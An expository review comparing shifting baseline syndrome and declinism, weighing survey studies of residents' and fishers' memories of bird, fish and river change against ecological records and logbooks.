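# Shifting baselines and declinism: when people miss real decline and when they see decline that is not there

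## The two biases and how to test them

Shifting baseline syndrome and declinism are two proposed biases in how people judge change over years and decades. Conservation scientists use the first term for a failure to notice real decline, in which people's idea of what is normal shifts along with the change and they underestimate how much has been lost. Declinism is the tendency to judge that things are getting worse whether or not they are. How to interpret public opinion therefore depends on which bias is the main problem, since shifting baselines could lead people to see little change during a serious loss, while declinism could lead them to complain of a serious loss when there is none. This matters most when a loss is slow and no single event marks it, as when a fishery thins or human skill gradually declines as people come to rely on AI systems.

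Both camps also cite the observation that older people tend to say things used to be better. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, trace an early example to 1903, when the Australian fisheries official H. C. Dannevig reported fishers' opinions on whether Murray cod had become scarcer. Opinion changed evenly from the younger fishers to the older ones, and Dannevig took this as plain evidence about the fish. Yet Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, found a similar age pattern in the belief that morality has declined, which they consider false. Older Americans reported a larger total decline than younger ones, but the same decline per year. An age gap can therefore arise because the old remember a better state that the young never saw, or because everyone imagines the same steady decline and the old add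 it up over more years, and opinions alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

The term comes from *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, a one-page essay by the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly (1995). Pauly argued that fisheries scientists take the stock sizes and species mix at the start of their careers as the baseline for judging later changes. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the newcomers adopt the smaller stocks as their baseline.

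This can hide a large loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a stock falls by a fifth during each scientific career. After four successive careers, 59 per cent of the original stock is gone, but each scientist has seen a loss of only 20 per cent. They have all read the data correctly but started the comparison too late.

Pauly argued that even trained professionals lose track of the past, but he offered no test of the idea. He recalled in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017) that he wrote the piece quickly, to fill a page after another contributor had let the journal down. By 2023, other works had cited it 1,560 times, according to Alleway and colleagues.

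Later researchers applied the idea to fishers, villagers and city residents, and divided it into two forms. In generational amnesia, younger people do not know what conditions were like before their own experience began. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that present conditions also held in the past. Older neighbours can correct generational amnesia by describing earlier conditions, unless they have personal amnesia themselves.

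In their review *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston illustrate the generational form with Japan, where forest still covers more than 70 per cent of the land. Over several generations, timber plantations and other modified forests replaced much of the old growth, and each generation grew up with the altered forest as its norm. Someone looking at a wooded hillside can therefore have no reason to suspect a loss. They attribute the syndrome to a lack of historical data, declining contact with nature and fading knowledge of plants and animals.

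Soga and Gaston say evidence for shifting baselines is accumulating rapidly, though most of it comes from fisheries and they did not search the literature systematically. A typical study from outside fisheries, on Alaska's Seward Peninsula, found that younger people were less aware than older ones of changes in the local water supply. Alleway and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that baselines vary over time, but they find little empirical work on why whole groups shift their baselines without noticing, and they cite research in which shifting baselines had little or no influence on how people perceived environmental change.

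### Declinism and rosy retrospection

Declinism gets its popular name from Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918), and for much of its history the word has referred to gloom about nations and civilisations. The psychological claim is broader and predicts that people will report decline in many areas of life, including those that have held steady or improved.

One proposed source of declinism is rosy retrospection, the habit of remembering the past as better than it felt at the time. In *Temporal Adjustments in the evaluation of events*, Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997) studied people on a trip to Europe, on a Thanksgiving vacation and on a three-week bicycle trip in California. They compared what people expected, felt during the event and recalled afterwards. In all three studies, people's expectations and memories were more positive than their experience. Distractions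 and disappointments produced negative thoughts during the event, but within days people rated it much more highly.

This could lead people to believe in decline, because they would be comparing the present with a past that has improved in memory. But the studies dealt with personal memories of holidays. Participants did not compare a society with how it was thirty years earlier, so the studies offer a possible mechanism for declinism but no direct evidence of it.

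A second mechanism works through people's view of themselves. According to *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, people who are high in a trait, such as being well read, project it back onto the children of their own youth. Today's children then seem worse by comparison, because people remember the earlier generation as better read than it was. The same process can also make today's children compare more favourably, as people high in a negative trait such as narcissism held weaker beliefs that the young were in decline.

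Believing in decline is not in itself an error. Warwick Business School reported that 70 per cent of people in the United Kingdom thought the world was getting worse, and the behavioural scientist Nick Chater put this down to rose-tinted memory and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. He may be right, but the poll figure cannot establish it, because "the world" has no unit of measurement and respondents may have had different things in mind. Some claims of decline are also true. An old fisher who says that large fish have become scarce has good support from a model, cited by Soga and Gaston, in which the world's biomass of predatory fish fell by two thirds in a century.

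A belief that things have declined, or that nothing has changed, counts as a mistake only where it conflicts with an independent record. Such a record is a measurement of the past that does not depend on anyone's present memory or changing standards.

### Sorting the errors

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) turned this rule into a scheme for classifying what people report. The scheme combines whether a real change took place with what people of different ages say about it.

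| What happened | What people report | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | People of all ages describe the change correctly | Accurate perception |
| Real change | Older people describe it; younger people report less change or none | Generational amnesia |
| Real change | People who lived through it say that the past was like the present | Personal amnesia |
| Real change | People say that the present is still like the past | Change blindness |
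| No change | People report a change | Memory illusion |
| No change | People report none | Accurate perception |

An imaginary pond shows how the cells differ. It held twenty species of bird thirty years ago and holds ten today. A long-standing resident who says there were twenty then and there are ten now perceives the change accurately. A younger neighbour who has only ever known ten and assumes there were always ten shows generational amnesia. Another long-standing resident, who once knew twenty but says there were always ten, shows personal amnesia. A fourth person, who says there are still twenty, shows change blindness, which means they have failed to register the change and still believe the pond is as it was.

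Personal amnesia is a mistake about the past and change blindness is a mistake about the present, but both lead people to answer "no change" when asked only whether something has changed. An interviewer has to ask for both the past level and the present level to tell them apart.

Now suppose that the pond held ten species all along. A resident who says "twenty then, ten now" has a memory illusion, a memory of a change that never happened. The accurate resident at the first pond says the same thing, and even a careful interview cannot tell them apart, because the difference is in the ponds' histories. Papworth and colleagues therefore require evidence of real change before anyone diagnoses shifting baseline syndrome. This requirement is hard to meet because people's memories are of most interest where nobody kept count.

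A scheme that only separates change from no change also has no separate category for people who exaggerate a real decline, such as someone who remembers forty species where there were twenty. It does not distinguish decline from improvement either. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It defines memory illusion to include distortions of the timing, size or nature of a real change, and it extends the scheme to places where nature has recovered.

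Gao and colleagues also widen the term "shifting baseline syndrome" to cover all four misperceptions, including change blindness and memory illusion. That suits a study of environmental error in general, but not one that asks whether people miss decline or invent it. Declinism predicts false memories of a richer past. If the term covers both these and their opposite, finding that shifting baseline syndrome is common does not show whether people underrate or overrate losses. It is better to reserve the term for generational and personal amnesia.

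### How things are, how they have changed, and what is acceptable

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two bodies of research comes from treating three kinds of judgement as one. A person may judge how things are now (how many fish species live in this river?), how they have changed (are there more or fewer than thirty years ago?) or what level is acceptable (are there enough?). A record can show that an answer to either of the first two questions is wrong, but not an answer to the third, because that depends on what people want from the river.

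The best-known definitions mix what people will tolerate with what they believe has happened. Soga and Gaston define shifting baseline syndrome as a gradual change in "accepted norms" for the natural environment, but they also describe it as a false perception that little has changed. They also say that conservation has no single correct baseline. If so, a person isn't making a factual mistake just by being content with a depleted river, though a conservationist may find that contentment regrettable.

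One of their own examples shows the difficulty. A century of fire exclusion had let the ponderosa pine forests of north-central Arizona grow much denser, and managers wanted to thin them. Rural residents near the forests were less likely to agree. Ostergren and colleagues (2008) inferred that people accustomed to dense forest find it hard to see a heavily thinned one as healthy. This is plausible, but the residents may have known that the forest had thickened and liked it that way. Their opposition is evidence about the third judgement, but only weak evidence about the second.

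The two biases are most alike when people's standards change, which can happen in either direction. Suppose water quality is scored from 0 to 100. In one town, quality falls from 70 to 60 while the level residents consider acceptable falls from 65 to 55. The water passes in both years, so residents may conclude that nothing has happened. In another town, quality rises from 60 to 70, but the acceptable level rises from 50 to 80. The water used to pass and now fails, so residents may conclude that it has got worse. The first town looks like a case of shifting baselines and the second like declinism, but in both, residents have relied on whether the water was acceptable instead of remembering its actual quality.

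In *the seven laws of declinism*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes how his standards shift when he marks student essays. The last essays to arrive tend to be rushed, and they sit on top of the pile, so quality improves as he reads down. He raises his standards without noticing, and has to adjust the grades at the end to avoid treating the better essays too harshly. He suggests that whole societies do something similar as they grow safer and richer. The marking example is only an anecdote, but it identifies a real hazard for survey research, which is mistaking a complaint about the present for a report of change.

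One way around the problem is to ask people about the present repeatedly over many years, and compare the answers with what people say when asked directly about change. Mastroianni and Gilbert did this, although shifts in people's standards between surveys can distort the repeated answers too.

### Hits, false alarms and the need for records

Two rates measure how well people detect decline. The hit rate is how often they report decline when it is real, and the false alarm rate is how often they report it when conditions held steady or improved. Shifting baseline syndrome predicts a low hit rate, and declinism predicts a high false alarm rate. The same population could show both, for example by overlooking a real decline in insects while believing that crime has risen when it has not.

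Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who always answers "worse" has a perfect hit rate, and someone who always answers "no worse" never raises a false alarm, but neither gives any information about the world. The gap between the rates is the useful measure. Suppose a researcher has 100 cases with good records, half of which involve real decline. People report decline in 40 of the 50 real cases and in 30 of the other 50. Of their 70 reports of decline, 40 are correct, or 57 per cent, which is hardly better than the 50 per cent the researcher would get by assuming decline in every case. With the same hit rate but only 5 false alarms, 40 of 45 reports would be correct, or 89 per cent.

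A fair test therefore needs cases of decline, stability and improvement. A study confined to real declines can show that people miss some of them, but it can't distinguish good judgment from habitual pessimism, and a study confined to things that have stayed the same or improved can't distinguish it from habitual optimism. Much of the existing research is lopsided in this way, with each group of researchers looking mainly at cases where the error it studies could appear. As Gao and colleagues note, most earlier studies of shifting baseline syndrome concern environmental degradation, whereas the work on moral decline concerns a loss that the researchers believe never happened.

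Cases of improvement are the most informative because the two biases predict different wrong answers. Someone whose baseline rises along with conditions will say that nothing has changed, while a declinist will say that things are worse. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* found that, on average, respondents did not think the young had improved on any trait, even though children's ability to delay gratification has been rising over the generations. Similarly, Alleway and colleagues mention recovering species that people regard as invasive or overabundant, apparently because those people took the depleted state as normal.

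These comparisons are only as good as their records, which can be flawed. Many records start too late. Soga and Gaston cite an analysis of biodiversity monitoring in Europe which found that most schemes began late in the twentieth century, when human pressure had already passed half its current level. A record may also measure the wrong thing, as total forest cover would in Japan. Accounts written at the time can be useful even without modern statistics. They may be incomplete or exaggerated, but memory has not altered them since. Pauly complained to Oceana that fisheries scientists dismiss old accounts of large fish as anecdotes, while astronomers use eclipses recorded in ancient Sumerian and Chinese documents.

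Official figures can contain the same kind of bias that researchers use them to detect. In the same interview, Pauly described a "presentist bias" in the world catch statistics of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. He said the agency corrects for missing data in the present but not in the past. As a result, earlier catches look smaller than they were, and the decline since then looks too small. A researcher who compared an old fisher's correct account of a steep decline with such figures could mistake it for a false alarm.

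## Residents' memories checked against wildlife and river records

Birds suit this kind of test well because ornithologists in Britain have counted them since the 1960s and most residents see at least a few species every day. Papworth and colleagues tested their classification scheme in a Yorkshire village by asking 50 residents about local birds. They chose some species that had become more common and some that had become scarcer, so a resident who assumed that all birds were disappearing would be partly wrong.

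Residents also named the three most common birds at the time and 20 years earlier, and 36 per cent gave the same three for both dates. Those answers could reflect personal amnesia, but they would also be correct if the same three species had remained the most common in the resident's village.

Older residents described the past more accurately than younger ones, but they were no better at describing the present. This pattern fits generational amnesia better than a difference in knowledge of birds, which should have made older residents more accurate about both periods.

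The bird counts are only a partial check on residents' memories. They begin in 1994, so for a paper published in 2009 they go back 15 years at most, while the question covered 20. They also cover the whole county, so they can't confirm which birds lived in any one village. A resident who correctly remembered sparrows leaving the village could appear mistaken if sparrow numbers had held steady across Yorkshire. With only 50 people, the figure of 36 per cent is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

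The same paper includes two studies of hunters in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the cases in which younger people tend to underestimate how far a resource has shrunk. The two studies are weaker evidence than the Yorkshire study because there is no long series of counts for the hunters' prey comparable to the one for British birds. An older hunter who reports a steeper decline may have lived through it, or may remember more game than there was. The review *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* also acknowledges this possibility.

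### Ten British birds, now and at age 18

In a larger study with a longer record, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues questioned 330 people online about ten British birds, including the house sparrow, the swallow and the cuckoo. Participants ranked the species they recognised from most to least common, once for the present and once for when they were 18. The researchers compared these rankings with data from two bird censuses that go back to 1966.

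People of all ages saw the present similarly, but older people's rankings of the past agreed better with the census data, even though they had to think back further. The pattern was the same in Yorkshire, but this study had more people and better records. A few participants also showed personal amnesia, according to Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020). They had a good grasp of which birds are common now but remembered no change.

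Jones and colleagues call the age difference generational amnesia, but the label does not quite fit, because all the participants were describing a year they had lived through. A 25-year-old had to think back only seven years, while a 70-year-old had to remember the late 1960s, so ignorance of the distant past can't explain why the younger participants did worse. Perhaps they had paid less attention to birds at 18 than earlier generations did at that age, or perhaps the older participants had since read about which species had declined.

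People can rank species without estimating how many sparrows there are, but their rankings don't show whether they underrate or exaggerate a general loss. If all ten species had halved in number, the correct ranking would be the same. A participant could therefore score perfectly while believing that Britain had lost almost all its birds or none of them. The title of Royal Holloway's 2020 announcement of the results, *Younger generation fail to notice environmental decline due to generational amnesia*, goes further than a test of rankings allows. The study is good evidence that younger people know less about which species used to be common, but it doesn't show how many birds they think have gone.

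The researchers also asked how much three declining species, the house sparrow, the cuckoo and the tree pipit, needed conservation. Older people were more likely than younger people to see a need for action. For the sparrow and the pipit, they were also more likely to know how the species was declining, according to Anthropocene. Knowing that a bird is disappearing may lead people to support protecting it, but older people may also be fonder of birds they grew up with, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. Seeing less need for conservation also doesn't in itself mean that someone is wrong about how a bird's numbers have changed.

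### A river that declined and then recovered

Gao and colleagues tested whether people notice when a decline turns into a recovery, which neither British study did. They studied Qunli New Town, a district of Harbin in north-east China that replaced a mostly rural settlement on the Songhua River. According to official documents, the river held 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 56 in 1990 and 34 in 2000. Cleaner water and restocking then raised the number to 64 by 2020, reversing two thirds of the loss. Restoration projects also created new parks and wetlands.

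One of the researchers lived in the town for several months and interviewed 42 people, mostly approached in streets and parks. The team used these interviews to design an online questionnaire, which asked how the area of green space, the water quality and the number of fish species had changed. They received 1,018 usable responses.

The correct answer depends on when a person first knew the place. Someone who has known the river since the 1980s should report a decline followed by a recovery, while someone who arrived in 2012 should report only improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore asked people when their experience of the area began and marked their answers accordingly, so that newcomers were not treated as forgetful for leaving out a decline that happened before they came.

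Most respondents judged the changes correctly on all three measures. They were least sure about fish, which live out of sight, but more than four in five still gave an answer. They were worse at dates, and 48 per cent chose the wrong year for the start of restoration at one of the town's wetlands. People seem able to judge the direction of a change correctly without knowing when it happened.

When people were wrong, they tended to say that conditions had improved. Some who had known the area before 2009, when the researchers say decline gave way to improvement, reported only the improvement. Gao and colleagues class this as personal amnesia, although the term strictly means thinking that nothing has changed. A 55-year-old electrician made a related error when he said that the site had always been empty, with "no nature and no people". It had held a large marsh, farmland and fishponds. People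 who remember the site as a wasteland will overestimate how much the new parks have improved it.

Declinism predicts that people will lean the other way, toward seeing decline. Results from one place can't refute it as a general tendency, particularly a place where developers had recently laid out parks that everybody could see. But the Harbin answers show that people asked about change don't automatically say "worse", even where much of what they had known was gone.

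### How far to trust the Harbin records

These conclusions depend on information from official documents, which Gao and colleagues describe as limited and relatively simple, but the best they could obtain. The fish figures they report have no values between 2000 and 2020, so on their own they can't establish that the low point came in 2009. The team chose that year because other data showed river restoration starting to take effect then. If fish had begun to recover several years earlier or later, the team would have marked some residents' accurate memories as wrong.

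Officials may also have made the restoration look more successful than it was. Residents who said the river had improved would then count as accurate for agreeing with the government, whatever they had seen themselves. This could produce both the high accuracy and the apparent lean towards improvement.

The results for television make it less likely that the questionnaire mainly measured how far people accepted the official story, though they don't rule it out. If it had, people who learned about the local environment from state-run television should have scored higher against the official documents than everyone else, but they scored lower. One interviewee repeated from television that the river had never been seriously polluted in this century, which Gao and colleagues say is untrue.

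The difference was small. According to the researchers' statistical model, these viewers gave about 5 per cent fewer correct answers overall, and about 8 per cent fewer on the area's past, than otherwise similar people. Television may have misled them, or people less interested in local nature may rely more on television. The model adjusted for people's stated interest in visiting nature, but that can't account for every difference between viewers and non-viewers.

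### When people got individual species wrong

People did much worse in Germany's Black Forest. In the preprint *Species changes are being misperceived*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues compared people's impressions of eight kinds of tree and ten species of bird with forestry statistics and bird records going back to the 1960s. Respondents rated how each species' abundance had changed since they were 18, on a five-step scale from strong decline to strong increase. The researchers counted only answers about species the respondent could identify from a picture, and 66 per cent of those answers were wrong.

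The most common error was reporting no change when there had been one. The researchers call this change blindness, but they asked only about the change, so some of these respondents may have had personal amnesia instead. Respondents judged declines more accurately than increases, often describing a growing population as stable.

Calling a growing population stable is the error predicted by shifting baselines, not by declinism. But pessimism could partly explain the better results for declining species, because anyone who assumes that wildlife is disappearing will be right about the species that are. The researchers recruited participants through posters, mailing lists and science events, and they say that the sample may lean towards environmentally minded people, who may have been prone to that assumption.

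The figure of 66 per cent also reflects strict marking. The researchers marked people wrong if they noticed that a bird had become more common but misjudged by how much. For trees, they counted any change of more than 5 per cent in the area a species covered as an increase or decrease. Few people could detect a change that small across about 6,000 square kilometres of forest. The bird records are also imperfect, since they combine expert opinion with mapped territories, and the researchers estimated the years without figures by drawing straight lines between the years that had them.

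Harbin's residents weren't necessarily better observers than the Black Forest's, because their task may have been easier. They had to recognise the broad course of three local conditions, including water quality, which some of them could smell, while the Germans had to judge how much up to 18 species had changed. People seem able to tell whether a place they know has got better or worse, but often can't say how a particular species has fared.

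### Which people were accurate

Age is a weaker guide to who notices change than the British results suggest. Haluza and Wagner (2025) surveyed 899 German-speaking people for *The Drifting Baseline Syndrome*. Younger participants were generally less likely to recognise a change in biodiversity, but the pattern did not hold across all age groups. Participants reported declines in familiar groups such as fish and birds, yet thought that the diversity of microbes had increased, which they could not have seen for themselves. The survey had no records to compare with the answers, so it can't show which age group was right, but it suggests that people's views don't simply become gloomier with each decade of life.

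In north-east Brazil, da Silva and colleagues found no significant age difference in how people thought the supply of medicinal trees had changed. They asked about 200 people in two rural communities whether ten native species had become more or less available since their childhood or since they first encountered them. One community lived beside a degraded forest and the other beside a forest that guards monitored. The researchers expected a wider age gap at the degraded site, but neither site had a significant one. Some of the older groups could, however, name more medicinal species than the youngest adults.

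The researchers suggest that older people may have passed on what they knew, and note that the trees commonly grow in small orchards on people's own land, where they would stay familiar even as the forest deteriorated. But they had no counts of the trees from the participants' childhoods, so young and old may have agreed because they were all right or because they were all wrong in the same way. The study is small and exploratory, and it mainly adds a warning that an age gap, or the lack of one, doesn't prove whether people's memories are accurate.

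In Harbin, how long people had known the area predicted how much they knew about its environment, but their age did not. The questionnaire included 14 factual questions about the environment before and after the new town, Qunli, was built. In the researchers' model, someone who had first known the place ten years earlier than an otherwise similar respondent would answer nearly a fifth more of them correctly. In most villages, older people have also known the area longer, so researchers who record only age can easily mistake the effect of experience for an effect of age. The two were less closely linked in Qunli because so many people had moved there recently, and a 30-year-old who grew up beside the old marsh might remember it well while a 60-year-old newcomer had no memory of it.

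People who had lived in or often visited the old settlement knew less than others about the new town's environment. An 88-year-old retired engineer who had worked at the pumping plant there said he had no reason to go back. Like the older Yorkshire villagers, such people can describe the past well without knowing the present especially well, and they need to know both to report change accurately.

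Some younger people learned about the past from others. A 22-year-old student in Harbin knew about the old grassland, bungalows and factories from a classmate whose family had moved away from the area. Jones and colleagues recommend more of this exchange between generations, though their survey did not test whether it works. Older people also pass on their distortions this way. A 69-year-old cleaner in Harbin described the wild duck eggs that her husband used to gather from the swamp, which is useful evidence that the swamp existed and had ducks. Nobody can check her memory that the eggs tasted far better than those sold today.

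Attention seems to matter at least as much as years of experience. Anthropocene reports that in the British survey, being able to recognise species by sight was more strongly associated with understanding population trends than age was. In Harbin, people who were more interested in nature and spent longer on each visit knew more, as did people with more education. Contact with nature alone had a weaker and less certain association with knowledge. One woman had travelled to Qunli every day as a schoolgirl but noticed only the tower blocks going up outside her classroom window.

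Some residents overestimated how well they knew their local environment. In Harbin, 12 per cent of respondents said they knew the area's past environment very well but scored below average and described it inaccurately, and 16 per cent did the same for its present environment.

People who have regular contact with animals can also be worse at estimating their numbers. *Social perception of mesocarnivores within hunting areas differs from actual species abundance* compared local people's beliefs about the abundance of medium-sized predators, such as badgers and martens, with field surveys. People generally thought the animals were more abundant than the surveys found, and hunters were further off than other residents for every predator except the red fox. The questions were about present numbers, so the answers don't show how well hunters remember change. But a hunter who overestimates how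 many badgers there are today will misjudge any change in their numbers unless he overestimates past numbers to the same degree.

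## Fishers' accounts of past catches

Fishers have more reason than most people to remember how plentiful fish used to be, because their income depended on it. Some also kept logbooks, so researchers can compare their memories with what they wrote at the time. But the best-known study of fishers' baselines, from Mexico, had no logbooks and compared the memories of different generations.

*Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reports interviews with 108 fishers from 11 communities in a region where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Forty were aged 15 to 30, 34 were aged 31 to 54 and 34 were over 55. The researchers asked each fisher about their best day's catch of Gulf grouper, the largest one they had ever landed, and which species and fishing sites had become depleted.

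The oldest group of fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted sites as the youngest group. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best days as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had once been common or that sites near shore had once been productive, although other fishers still remembered this.

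The researchers found no evidence that losses had been slower during the younger fishers' careers, so the young may have reported less loss partly because they had fished for fewer years. Mastroianni and Gilbert found a similar age pattern in the belief that morality has declined, a belief they consider false, so the pattern in Mexico doesn't by itself show that the old fishers' accounts were accurate.

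### Different experience or different perception?

Papworth and colleagues object that the Mexican results show a difference in experience, not in how people perceive the state of the sea. A 20-year-old who says he caught three groupers on his best day is answering correctly. His answer doesn't show what he thinks his grandfather caught, so it can't show that he underestimates the decline.

Older fishers also tend to have larger record catches even when the fish have not changed, because they have had more chances to set a record. Suppose that an exceptional catch comes on average once in 5,000 fishing days, and that fishers go out 200 days a year. A fisher then has an 18 per cent chance of having had such a catch after five years, and an 80 per cent chance after 40. This effect is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference, but it means that the gap between generations overstates the change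 in the fish.

The objection has less force against the finding that few young fishers knew large species had once been common, because that finding concerns their beliefs about the sea rather than their own careers. If the old fishers were right about the past, the young were unaware of a real decline, but the Mexican interviews alone can't establish whether the old fishers were right.

A study in Brazil had better evidence of what had happened to the fish. For *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, Bender, Machado and colleagues interviewed 214 fishers in Arraial do Cabo, a fishing community in Rio de Janeiro state, and compared their answers with 16 years of bluefish landings and with divers' counts of reef fish between 1992 and 2012. Bluefish landings per hour of fishing declined overall but varied greatly from year to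 year. Divers saw fewer groupers from 1997 onwards, and they did not record one large parrotfish species on their survey routes after 1995.

About 83 per cent of the fishers said that exploited species had become scarcer, but they differed in how many species they thought were affected. Among line fishers, those with more than 30 years' experience named 10.5 overexploited species on average, while those with less than 16 years named 2. The gap was similar among beach-net fishers and among spearfishers. Lovell, Johnson and colleagues, in *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation*, found that people with more experience on three Caribbean islands also named more species as depleted.

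The Brazilian records show that the less experienced fishers weren't working in a stable fishery. They can't show whether the true number of overexploited species was closer to 2 or 10, because the landings cover only bluefish and the researchers analysed the divers' counts only for groupers and parrotfishes. A beginner may also know fewer species by name, which would shorten his list even if he understood the general decline.

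The landings records support the direction of change since 1992, when they begin, but they cannot be used to check memories of earlier catches. Line fishers recalled best catches of bluefish averaging about 1,200 kilograms in the 1960s, compared with about 370 kilograms at the time of the interviews, a fall of roughly 70 per cent. Fishers using beach nets recalled a fall of about 80 per cent. These answers are more useful than the Mexican ones because the researchers asked for the year of each catch and could plot catches against time instead of only against age.

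### When memory exaggerates the past

Other researchers worry that old fishers overestimate their past catches. In the commentary *Shifting baselines and memory illusions*, Daw (2010) pointed out that fishing typically produces many modest catches and a few enormous ones. Scientists usually transform such data mathematically so that the extreme values don't dominate the trend. Daw asked whether the human brain can do something similar, or whether the excitement of an occasional bumper catch makes the general trend impossible to see. If old fishers mainly remember their best days and compare them with an ordinary day now, they will exaggerate the decline or report one that never happened.

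In *How does the accuracy of fisher knowledge affect seahorse conservation status?*, O'Donnell, Pajaro and Vincent (2010) wanted to reconstruct the history of a seahorse fishery in the Philippines with few official data. They combined interviews about earlier catches with logbooks from more recent years. The fishers described a historic decline, but the later logbooks showed no such trend. The researchers concluded that interviews may exaggerate early catch rates.

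That conclusion is less certain than it may seem because, as Daw noted, the researchers had no logbooks they could compare directly with the interviews. Catches may have fallen before the logbooks began and then levelled off, in which case the fishers were right. The longest-serving fisher reported the greatest decline, which Daw recognised could be explained by either generational amnesia among the others or a memory illusion in that fisher.

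The choice between these explanations affects how endangered the seahorses appear to be. Suppose that fishers remember catching 50 seahorses a night and that the first logbooks show an average of 10. Catches fell by 80 per cent if the memories are accurate, but by 60 per cent if fishers remember twice as many as they really caught. In the actual study, using the memories without correction produced the steepest estimated declines and the highest estimates of extinction risk. But O'Donnell and colleagues warned that scientists who use only recent data may underestimate the risk.

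### Memories compared with logbooks

In *Comparing fisher interviews, logbooks, and catch landings estimates of extraction rates*, O'Donnell, Molloy and Vincent (2012) compared estimates of seahorse catches in a small Philippine fishery from 1996 to 2007, using interviews, logbooks and observed landings. Fishers greatly overestimated their "typical" catch, but their estimates of a "bad" catch were similar to those from the other sources. A fisher's recollection of his catch in a particular year also did not correlate with his observed landings that year.

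But the interviews, like the other two sources, showed no trend over those years, so the fishers did not report a decline that hadn't happened. A person can be badly wrong about how much he caught and still be right about whether it changed, as long as he exaggerates every year to the same degree. If he caught 10 seahorses a night in both 1996 and 2007 but remembers 20 for both, he overstates his catch but correctly reports no change.

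A researcher who joins the two kinds of data can create an apparent decline. If the researcher uses that fisher's remembered figure of 20 for the earlier years and his logbook figure of 10 for the later ones, the combined series falls by half where they meet. This may have contributed to the decline in the 2010 study, where the early figures came from interviews and the later ones from logbooks.

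A single fisher's memories can create a false decline only if he exaggerates older catches more than recent ones. Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues, in *Setting the Record Straight*, tested for this along the coast of Queensland, Australia. They interviewed about 250 fishers and obtained suitable catch records for 74 of them, the oldest dating from 1964. They asked for the records only at the end of the interview, so that nobody could look up the answers. They also used events such as the purchase of a new boat to help fishers date their memories.

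The fishers recalled good and poor days reliably. A catch they described as good was larger than 89 per cent of the catches recorded in the same period, and one they described as poor was larger than only 18 per cent. Neither figure changed significantly with the number of years since the catch.

They were less reliable about typical days. Even for the past year, the typical catch they gave was 10.8 per cent above the mean of their records and 35.7 per cent above the median, or middle value. The two figures differ because an occasional huge catch raises the mean much more than the median. On five days with catches of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 kilograms, the median is 10 but the mean is 20. A fisher who calls 20 kilograms typical may be remembering accurately and thinking of the mean. The 10.8 per cent excess over the mean is also small enough to be due to chance.

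The increase in this excess over time matters more for judging decline. For each year that had passed, the excess grew by about 0.65 percentage points relative to the mean and 1.31 points relative to the median. At the first rate, fishers would overstate their average catch from 30 years ago by about 30 per cent. If the true average had stayed at 100 kilograms, they would give 130 kilograms for 30 years ago and 111 for today, and believe that catches had fallen by 15 per cent. If catches had really halved, they would report a fall of 57 per cent.

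Errors of memory can therefore make a stable fishery seem to have declined modestly, but an error of this size could not produce the falls of 70 to 80 per cent that fishers described in Brazil. Those fishers also reported their best catches, and in Queensland fishers' memories of good days did not become more exaggerated over time. The comparison isn't exact, because the best day of a lifetime is rarer than a good day and more tempting to embellish.

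Thurstan and colleagues present their findings as evidence for shifting baseline syndrome, but this interpretation is hard to accept. Personal amnesia would make past catches seem more like present ones, so people in a declining fishery would underestimate them. The Queensland fishers overestimated past catches, and increasingly so. This could be partly because bad events fade from memory faster than good ones, though the fishers still recalled poor days well when asked about them directly. The researchers suspect that memories of large catches raise fishers' estimates of a typical catch.

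The study may make fishers' memories look better than they usually are. People willing to hand over their records may be unusually confident about them, and the study helped respondents build a timeline before asking about the past, which most surveys don't do. Many logbooks also leave out days when the fisher caught nothing. In the 16 logbooks that included those days, counting them increased the overestimate by a further 12 per cent.

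### Age differences across 73 studies

Few studies compare people's accounts with their personal logbooks, and most still compare what younger and older people say. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) combined 73 such studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people perceived the environment. More than half of these measures concerned climate change, and about 80 per cent came from people who work in industries such as farming and fishing.

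The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to calculate an average effect, so they used vote counting. Each measure counted as one vote, for either older or younger people having the higher baseline. A measure with several results counted as unclear unless more than 70 per cent of them pointed the same way. Measures where older people reported more environmental change also counted as votes for a higher baseline among the old, although Soga and Gaston acknowledge that this is indirect evidence.

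Of the 77 measures, 13 were unclear. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the remaining 64, or 86 per cent. They also had it in 22 of the 23 measures of natural resource depletion, which mostly concerned fish. If older and younger people were equally likely to have the higher baseline, a split as uneven as 55 out of 64 would be extremely unlikely.

However, a vote does not reflect the size of the gap or the quality of the study. A slight difference among a few dozen people counts as much as a large difference among a thousand. In one Italian study, the youngest generation of fishers named over 80 per cent fewer depleted species living on or near the seabed than the oldest, while other studies found almost no difference between age groups. The average study scored 2 out of 5 for quality, and only half accounted for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the age gap.

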